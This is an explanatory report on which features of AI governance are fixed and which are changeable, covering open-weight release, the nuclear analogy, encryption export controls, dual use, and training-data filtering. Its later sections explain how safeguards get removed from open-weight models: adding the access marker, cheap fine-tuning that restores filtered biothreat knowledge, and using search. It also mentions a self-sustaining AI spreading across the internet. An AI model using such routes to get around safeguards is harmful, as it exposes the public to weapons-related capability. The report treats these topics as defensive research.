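# Features of AI that governance policy cannot change

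## AI as an object of governance

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Anyone who drafts such a rule has to make assumptions about what the technology costs to make, how it spreads, and who knows how to build it. Some of these assumptions are now taken for granted: that nobody can recall a released model, that the same system can help both a hospital and a malware author, that each capability gets cheaper to produce, and that the knowledge is everywhere. How far these assumptions hold depends on how a model is made and distributed.

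### From training run to user

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is a convenient example. It is a language model, a program that continues text. Nearly all of its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it combines with its input to predict what comes next. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to DeepSeek (2026). Before training, a model's weights are random and its output is gibberish. Training computes useful values for them. In the first phase, pre-training, DeepSeek ran the model over 33 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicted each next token, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely next time.

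Training a model takes compute, which can mean either the total number of arithmetic operations in a job (FLOP) or the number that the available chips can do per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for every weight in use. V4-Pro has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only 49 billion of the weights work on any one token, so the rule gives 6 × 49 billion weights × 33 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need roughly three hundred years to do this, while ten thousand of them would need eleven days under ideal conditions. This is why developers train large models in data centres.

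Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained a set of specialist models from it, in fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned first from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good attempts. DeepSeek then merged the specialists by distillation, training a single student model to match their outputs.

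Training produced an 865-gigabyte file, small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive. The programmer Simon Willison noted its size when the model appeared (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*). Running the model on new text, called inference, takes far less computation than training, about two operations per active weight per token. At that rate, the pre-training run used as many operations as generating a hundred billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Inference still requires several data-centre chips rather than a laptop, because the machine has to keep all 865 gigabytes of weights in fast memory.

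DeepSeek's V4-Pro is an open-weight model. The company published its weights under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone copy, alter and resell the work, so other companies can serve the model from their own machines, as NVIDIA (2026) does. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send it text over the internet and receive answers. When DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August 2026, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, at first found the update only as a hosted service, then added to the same post that the weights were available for download. Before the weights were released, DeepSeek could have refused a customer or withdrawn the update altogether. Once people had downloaded the weights, it had no such power over their copies.

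### The nuclear comparison

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* in War on the Rocks, but the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres both proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) reports and rejects that proposal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record.

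Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is attractive partly because of the scale of the possible harm, and partly because nuclear control has, within limits, worked. It has worked largely for physical reasons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share takes an industrial plant full of centrifuges. A state that wants the material must mine, process and move it, and each step involves something inspectors can examine.

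IAEA inspectors compare a state's records with the material on site, which the agency likens to a bank audit. They also seal equipment and check on the next visit whether anyone has opened the seals. They wipe surfaces to collect dust, because, as Georgia Tech explains, a particle smaller than a speck can reveal whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the agreed level. An IAEA overview lists 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, 25,600 seals and 2,975 verifications in the field. The inspectors are therefore dealing with things they can count at locations they know. Even so, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded the system for a time.

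Physics made nuclear inspection possible, but states still had to agree to it. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only on how many on-site inspections a year each side would accept. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* traces the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology to long political, legal and technical bargaining, rather than to the technology itself, and adds that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line ran. Critics who contrast an orderly nuclear regime with an unruly AI industry tend to compare the outcome of that bargaining with AI governance at its start.

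The comparison with nuclear technology fits some parts of AI better than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds parallels between advanced chips and nuclear material. Both are dual-use, expensive and countable, and both come from a small number of suppliers. Chips emit no radiation, however, so border guards cannot detect them as they detect plutonium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and treats a training run as the counterpart of uranium enrichment, with chips as the input that is hard to make. The comparison fails for trained weights, which, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied for the price of a hard drive. Hatz reports that a 2024 study of compute governance by Sastry and colleagues observed that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

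### Koonin's argument that AI is different

The strongest recent statement of the difference is *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, June 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former Under Secretary for Science in the US Department of Energy, accepts that AI poses serious risks. He argues that global limits on its development would run into three hard constraints.

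He calls the first the verification problem. Weight files can be copied in seconds and sent across borders without a physical shipment. The methods are published, including the transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with compute. The chips are sold commercially. He argues that training leaves no signature, because from outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same as running a weather forecast. He ranks technologies by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, biological weapons are in the middle because companies that synthesise DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences, and AI is the hardest because inspectors have nothing to look for.

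Some of these claims are imprecise. V4-Pro's 865 gigabytes take about two hours to transfer over a gigabit connection, not seconds, though the difference matters little. Koonin's remark that for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" matters more. It is true of someone who wants to run or modify an existing model, but pre-training V4-Pro took 2.7 million chip-hours at the ideal chip speed assumed above, which few credit cards could cover. Koonin's four supporting points are also of different kinds. Perfect copying is a property of digital information, publishing methods is a habit of researchers, and the open sale of chips is a matter of commerce and trade law. Whether training is invisible is an empirical question, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI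 agreements without speculative advances in technology.

The self-interest problem is that states keep agreements while compliance is easy and defect when it becomes burdensome. Koonin cites climate policy as a precedent, since emissions have persistently exceeded what governments promised at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris. He expects worse for AI because its advantages are military as well as economic, so a state that holds back while its rival proceeds accepts a strategic loss. The burden would also fall unevenly, because outsiders can observe whether an open society complies, whereas a closed one can treat compliance as optional. His remaining constraint, the beneficial applications problem, is that restraint would mean giving up better diagnostics and faster drug development. He doubts that any administration could maintain such restraint against the people who would benefit from these advances.

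These two constraints come from how governments behave towards rivals and how voters respond to costs, not from the technology itself. They may be harder to overcome than technical constraints, but they can ease even when the technology becomes no easier to control, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, but two decades later both powers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, Moscow saw the first proposal as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the treaty became possible once each side could destroy the other. Uranium had meanwhile become easier to enrich, which on its own would have made control harder.

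Others draw different conclusions from the same rivalry. The historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover Institution working paper (2026), argues that the race between Washington and Beijing is the reason to move quickly to détente and AI arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, sides with Koonin against arms control because, in its view, governments cannot count and cap a general-purpose capability as they can warheads. Yet it describes the contest as one over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent, which states would not compete over if they were freely available to all. Martin and Kelly (2026) take the position furthest from Koonin's, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

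Koonin distinguishes between regulating the use of AI within a country, in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, and regulating the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier. He does not contest rules on use, which he regards as feasible and already under way, and his constraints apply in full only to frontier development. He thinks much of the debate relies on the plausibility of regulating use to argue for regulating development. His distinction leaves out a middle case, which *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes: regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Such a rule would cover development, but only inside one jurisdiction. Koonin objects that a laboratory under unwelcome supervision could move abroad or publish its weights, whereas a bank cannot do without its charter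 and its access to the central bank.

Even so, his proposals include a domestic regime of roughly this type. Frontier laboratories in the United States would have to document capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and give a government body confidential access to those records. He would also spend on defence against AI-enabled attacks, keep American laboratories at the frontier as a goal in itself, and seek international agreements only on narrow matters such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons or attacks on nuclear command systems. Two of his recommendations fit poorly with the idea of hard constraints. He wants developers to secure their model weights, which makes sense only if weights can be contained until somebody steals or releases them, even though they can be copied in seconds. He also wants public money for interpretability, the study of what a network has learned and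 how it works internally, because advances could make future oversight easier. He says that research might widen the limits he describes.

### The four claimed constants

Three claims about the technology appear in Koonin's paper. The first is that once weights are public, anyone can copy and share them at almost no cost, and no authority can find every copy. The second, dual use, is that whatever makes a model good at protective or civilian work also makes it good at harmful work, so a rule cannot remove one and leave the other. The third is that too many people in too many countries already understand how to build these systems for any government to contain the knowledge.

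Efficiency gains play little part in his argument, although the picture of a bedroom laboratory depends on them. The claim is that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, so any compute limit goes out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* applies this to laws that use compute to identify high-risk models, which experts would have to revise often. V4-Pro shows a related saving in inference. DeepSeek, its developer, estimates that on a text of a million tokens the model needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

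Misjudging whether any of the four features is fixed leads to bad policy. A feature is fixed if no government able to act on it could change it by means it would accept, and effort spent trying to change such a feature is wasted. For example, a court could not enforce a recall of V4-Pro's April weights because it could not locate the hard drives that hold them. A government that wrongly accepts a feature as fixed gives up a policy option without considering it. Koonin's first recommendation is that policy should accept the constraints explicitly. If a legislature applied this to the sale of chips and was wrong about the constraint, it would have stopped requiring export licences for the only part of the system that still has to be physically shipped.

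## What makes a feature of a technology unalterable

The United States can require export licences for AI chips because American companies design most of the advanced ones. A country that only buys chips has no such power over their spread. One government can therefore change a feature that another cannot, so a claim that policy cannot change a feature is incomplete unless it specifies the government.

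A fixed feature is one that no government could change without consequences it would refuse to accept. The clearest case in AI is that digital files can be copied perfectly. A conditional feature becomes fixed only after some earlier choice. For example, the spread of V4-Pro's weights became fixed once DeepSeek released them, but DeepSeek could have kept them on its own machines. A contingent feature, such as the open sale of chips, looks constant but depends on prices, laws or institutions that policy can change.

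Which of these classes a feature belongs to depends on who is trying to change it, how long they have, what sacrifices they will accept and what they aim to achieve. The actor may be one state, a coalition or all the major powers. A few governments acting together can restrict who makes advanced AI chips, because the chips depend on memory and manufacturing equipment from a handful of suppliers. But a worldwide limit on training would need every country able to train a large model to take part. The period matters because a control can hold for a year and fail over ten. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) expects that a legal limit on training compute would not hold back progress for more than a few months unless research were also restricted.

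The drawbacks of a measure matter because governments could do many things that they never would. If an AI system spread across the internet and kept itself running, they could try to stop it with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or by shutting down the internet. Barnett cites a RAND report on such measures and doubts that even these would be enough. Finally, it matters whether the aim is to prevent something or only to delay it. A control that some people can evade won't keep a technology from everyone forever, but it may delay its spread by five years. The delay is useful if someone uses the time, for instance to develop a vaccine before a disease spreads.

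### Early choices and entrenchment

Much of the theory behind these distinctions predates modern AI. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people can build a political purpose into a design that could easily have been different. His best-known example is the Long Island road bridges that the planner Robert Moses supposedly built too low for buses, so that poor and Black New Yorkers without cars could not reach the beaches. He thought other technologies require a certain kind of authority, or at least suit it much better than the alternatives. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command whoever owns it.

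The bridge story is doubtful. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that New York already banned buses from those parkways, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe called the story an allegation when he retold it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. Winner's distinction does not depend on the story. The height of a bridge is contingent, since a later government can pay to raise it. The bomb's chain of command is conditional, since a state needs one only if it has the bomb. Winner thought that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before their choice becomes fixed in investment, equipment and habit.

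David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology*, also from 1980, why societies so often miss that moment. Early on, they can still change a technology but do not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is visible, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political reason: by then the technology has supporters with an interest in keeping it. Sunk costs have a similar effect. Dafoe gives the example of American cities that spread out around the car, where it is now hard to create a dense centre for pedestrians.

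Entrenchment makes a technology slower and more expensive to change over time, but a government with enough money or enough fear can still change it. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them within hours, when it may still know little about what people will do with the model.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list methods for doing this, including keeping alternative technologies available and managing entrenchment before it sets in. Collingridge also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones, because large units depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure that a society cannot easily replace.

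### Competition between states and firms

Entrenchment explains why a society keeps a technology, but not why it adopts one that many of its members dislike. Dafoe attributes such adoption to competition. In 2015 he published a typology of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies adapt to it. Winner's bridges are an example of what Dafoe calls technological politics, and the car-bound city is an example of technological momentum. Other varieties emphasise unintended consequences, or long trends that nobody seems to steer, such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

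Scholars who study one invention closely usually find people making choices, while those who study centuries find regularities. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He imagines an observer who notices that the tides follow the Moon but doesn't know about gravity. He says colleagues who study how wind and thrown stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, but the observer still needs to explain the mechanism behind it.

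In the mechanism Dafoe proposes, one group gains a military or economic advantage by adopting a new technology. Other groups can ignore the technology for a while, but eventually they must adopt it too or lose resources to the group that did. This can happen without a war, because governments and firms act on the threat of losing.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and, according to Dafoe, paid them not to make guns until the country had lost the skill. That is probably an overstatement, since Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in modest numbers, but Japan did fall far behind European weaponry. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Japan went through fifteen years of upheaval and then industrialised.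 An island state had held back a military technology for about two centuries, but when this stopped working depended on foreign navies.

States also shape competition through alliances, trade rules and arms treaties, so a critic can reply that a technology adopted under competitive pressure is still the product of political decisions. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that a technology is unavoidable as having social causes of its own, and notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinism. Citizens who think they have no choice about a technology are unlikely to demand a say in it. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if the public regarded advanced AI as inevitable. This gives the objection some extra force, although he worked out the theory years before he joined.

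Dafoe accepts in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter, that global institutions could in principle govern the harmful effects of competition, though he ranks rivalry between great powers among the hardest things to govern. He also told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He replies to the critics that reformers who underestimate competitive pressure will spend their effort where others push back just as hard.

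Much of this disagreement disappears once each side specifies which actor it means. A single state can do almost nothing to change the competition with its rivals, but the major powers together could agree to limit it, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. Similarly, no government can solve Koonin's self-interest problem alone, but governments might be able to solve it together. The open questions are how much the members of an agreement would have to give up and whether they could trust one another to keep it.

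### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Barnett, writing in August 2026, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He assumes that states would do this by banning training runs above a set amount of compute, moving all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and tracking new chips from the factory. Monitoring equipment would check that nobody used the chips for banned training. States would also inspect one another and restrict research that weakened the limit. People could still use existing models.

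The regime concentrates on training because inference is much harder to police. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone had trained what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters. His term covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either.

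He identifies fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | None |
| Compute limit | None | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and greater use of inference |
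| Dangerous models | None | None | Development of such a model; its release; release of models that can operate autonomously |
| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | None |

Every pathway that involves a dangerous model falls in the worst category, partly because a developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy. These are conditional features in this report's terms, because the option is still open until somebody trains the model. Barnett considers the hardware and political failures recoverable, though often with difficulty. A recoverable failure can still lead to a permanent one. For example, he rates states' refusal of verification as reversible, but counts it among eight pathways that could directly cause the development of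 a dangerous model. Inspectors who gained access after that happened would be too late.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he gives no method for reaching them. His employer, MIRI, advocates an international halt to frontier AI development, so its researchers have reason to stress how easily the chance for a halt could be lost. The categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible.

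His standard is also demanding, since he envisions a worldwide regime that gives each state high confidence that the others are complying. He grants that the measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much less. A hidden stock of chips could defeat a regime that must prevent every dangerous training run, but do only modest damage to one meant to slow training.

Barnett's advice also conflicts with Collingridge's preference for small units. Barnett wants governments to keep chip production in few factories and to steer customers towards renting chips in large data centres rather than buying their own, because inspectors can find large sites. Collingridge had in mind a society that needs to change its own technology, rather than governments that need to stop someone else's, as Barnett does. Both face the problem of acting before the harm is visible. Barnett recommends acting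 early because, he says, nobody knows where the points of no return lie. Governments would be paying for an option they might never need, although he expects the cost today to be relatively small.

### Encryption export controls in the 1990s

The American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption is a useful test of these definitions because the technology was software and the outcome is known. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the method is sound, an attacker has to try the possible keys one by one, and each additional bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (roughly 3 × 10²⁶) times as many.

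In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, so Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser there and a weak one abroad. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export version in about eight days, using computers at several research institutions.

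By then strong encryption was already available overseas. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The controls treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export the book *Applied Cryptography* but not a floppy disk containing the same source code (the human-readable text of a program) that was printed in the book. PGP's publishers used this difference in 1997, printing the code of a new version as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into software. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 cryptographic products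 from 35 countries outside the United States.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export controls on encryption in court. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government could not make him ask permission to speak. The district court agreed that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld its decision against the licensing rules by two votes to one. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. Bernstein's victory therefore set no binding appellate precedent, although another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000)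 that the First Amendment protects source code. The litigation made the controls harder to keep, because the government had to defend requiring a licence to publish text as well as to ship equipment.

The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls, and the new rules allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits. But in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let programmers post public source code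 if they notified the government.

From 1991 at the latest, the United States acting alone could not keep strong encryption from determined foreigners, and its export controls failed to do so. The strength of encryption in ordinary American products was still open to policy, and the controls did affect it. Exported browsers generally used weak keys for most of the 1990s, and most people use whatever their software provides. The controls therefore probably delayed everyday use of strong encryption by several years, though the exact delay is hard to establish. Most web traffic stayed unencrypted for more than a decade after the United States relaxed the controls, so expense, slower connections and indifference must also have held encryption back.

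The value of the delay is also uncertain, because intelligence agencies have not published what they learned from weakly encrypted foreign messages. Some of the harm came much later. In 2015 researchers discovered that many web servers still accepted the short keys designed for export, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. The flaw, known as FREAK, exposed users in the United States as well as abroad.

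## General-purpose and dual-use capabilities

A language model is both dual use and general, which are different properties. Encryption is dual use because it protects a bank's customers and a drug trafficker equally well. The American controls of the 1990s could therefore only weaken it for both. A general technology has many capabilities, including some that its developer never planned. A vaccine plant is dual use but not general, because its equipment can grow a virus for a vaccine or a weapon but can do little else.

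AI can also be dual use without being general-purpose. ESM-2 is a family of protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The models can't do general tasks such as writing a letter, but they can predict how a mutation will affect a viral protein. Those predictions are useful both to vaccine designers and to someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous.

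The two properties cause different problems for regulators. A regulator can know what a dual-use system does without knowing whether its user means harm, but with a general system the regulator doesn't know what people will ask it to do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, compare general models with older systems built for one task. An auditor can use past loans with known outcomes to test a system that scores loan applicants, and can check whether it discriminates. A general model may screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and each use carries different risks. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm. They would regulate uses instead. That works for banks and hospitals, which regulators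 can identify, but less well for an anonymous user who wants help with a weapon.

### Why some dual-use technologies escape arms control

Almost every weapon has a related civilian technology, yet states have agreed to limit only some weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain part of the difference with two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

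Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so an agreement needs closer inspection. High integration makes that inspection dangerous for the state that allows it. For example, an inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones also learns how the country builds its other drones. When a technology has both features, inspections close enough to catch cheating reveal more than governments will accept.

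Vaynman and Volpe applied this theory to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with few obstacles of this kind | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from about 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

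They call the last category a "dead zone". Of its five cases, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to offer Moscow a way to verify that the shuttle was harmless. A 1984 report to Congress said that inspections close enough to settle such questions could expose American secrets.

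Military and civilian rockets, by contrast, became easier to distinguish. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American analysts could then tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The Soviet Union hadn't moved its missiles to help the negotiators, but the episode shows that distinguishability can be a contingent feature, because it depends partly on choices about design and deployment.

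Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian AI systems differ only in their code, and both the economy and the armed forces are likely to use AI almost everywhere. They conclude that states would do better to agree on limits to behaviour than to capabilities. However, the 24 technologies they studied are all weapons or vehicles for weapons. They left out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors, partly because states had little reason to limit them. Much military AI also only supports weapons, so their forecast applies the theory to a kind of technology on which they did not test it.

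Where AI belongs also depends on what an agreement would limit. If it bans military uses of trained models, Vaynman and Volpe are probably right. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army, and an inspector would find no difference in the weights. A cap on the size of every training run would make violations easier to detect, because civilian runs above the cap would also be violations and inspectors would not have to separate the two uses. They would still have to find large clusters of chips and check what ran on them, which could expose commercial secrets, and the cap would stop civilian projects along with military ones.

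### One skill for attackers and defenders

The search for software flaws shows how close the two uses can be. In 2014, engineers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but the server did not check the stated length. If the visitor sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte and the data stored next to it in memory, which might include passwords.

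To find the Heartbleed flaw, someone has to read the code that handles the message, notice the missing check, send a false length and see whether the reply is too long. A defender who wants to add the check and an attacker who wants to collect passwords follow the same steps. The repair also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is, and they can exploit it on servers whose owners have not installed the repair. Within days of the announcement, an intruder used Heartbleed to take about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

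A model that is good at the steps cyberattackers and defenders share will help both, and no government can make that skill useful only to defenders. Later steps are easier to classify as attack or defense, since breaking into a network has no defensive purpose unless its owner has agreed to a test. Policy can also change when each group gets access. If defenders can use a new model several months before everyone else, they can repair many flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

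Developers have started to separate legitimate from harmful uses by controlling access to the capability. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. The same month OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to selected testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. These controls work only while the developer hosts the model, because it can then check who a customer is, block suspicious answers and close accounts. A government can also order it to take these steps.

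Even on a hosted model, the developer has to guess what a user intends. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. Working with a specialist in arms export law, the institute asked the models simple questions without trying to trick them. Each model produced information that American law would probably treat as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests do not show whether the information was correct.

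Whether an AI system can legally give an answer containing controlled technical information depends partly on the recipient's nationality and location. Users can lie about where they are, and an expert may need hours to classify a single document. A developer could block the whole subject, but the controlled categories cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields, so students and engineers would lose a useful tool. Just Security recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere. This approach still requires a choice about how much civilian use to give up, which no filter can avoid.

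*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to build access control into the model itself. During training, the model learns to give hazardous answers only when its reply starts with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The developer's server adds the marker for approved users, and the model still refuses anyone who pastes it into a question. The method depends on the developer controlling the server, because someone who downloads the weights and runs them can add the marker to the start of the reply. More generally, safeguards that developers add after training do not reliably survive in open-weight models.

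### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that has never learned a dangerous fact cannot be tricked into revealing it unless an attacker teaches it the fact first. For this reason, a developer may filter the training data, removing hazardous material before pre-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion weights. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they deleted all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pre-training collection. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the collection. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

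The researchers measured dual-use biology with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. Such tests are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

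Deleting whole documents also discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document deletion, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest was tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that much more capable models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

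The important test of filtering for open-weight models is how much work it takes to restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models (trained them further) on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the 550 billion that the models had already been trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would now cost less than $100 in computing.

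Maiwald and colleagues then ran a similar test on protein models. They trained versions of ESM-2 with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. The largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and about as good on other proteins. Most of the decline was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, but slightly reduced performance on other proteins.

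An attacker also needs suitable data and the skill to use it, which these prices don't include. O'Brien and colleagues took their attack material from biology, chemistry and cyber-security datasets that, together with their accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. A collection of real weapons knowledge could be much harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences are easier to get because researchers share them in public databases. A filter may therefore stop an amateur with a downloaded chatbot but make almost no difference to a laboratory that already works on viruses.

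The cost of fine-tuning larger models is uncertain. If 305 million tokens were also enough for a model such as V4-Pro, fine-tuning would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly $300 of chip time at the price and efficiency that Maiwald's team assumes, though the attacker would need many chips at once to hold a model of that size. It is unclear whether the token count would stay so low, because the two studies of scale reached opposite results. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

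Filtering has a further weakness that more training compute won't fix. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer a question about biological threats when the relevant passage was included in the prompt, so an assistant with a search tool can look up what it never learned. The researchers added another safeguard that blocked this, but it failed when they combined search with fine-tuning.

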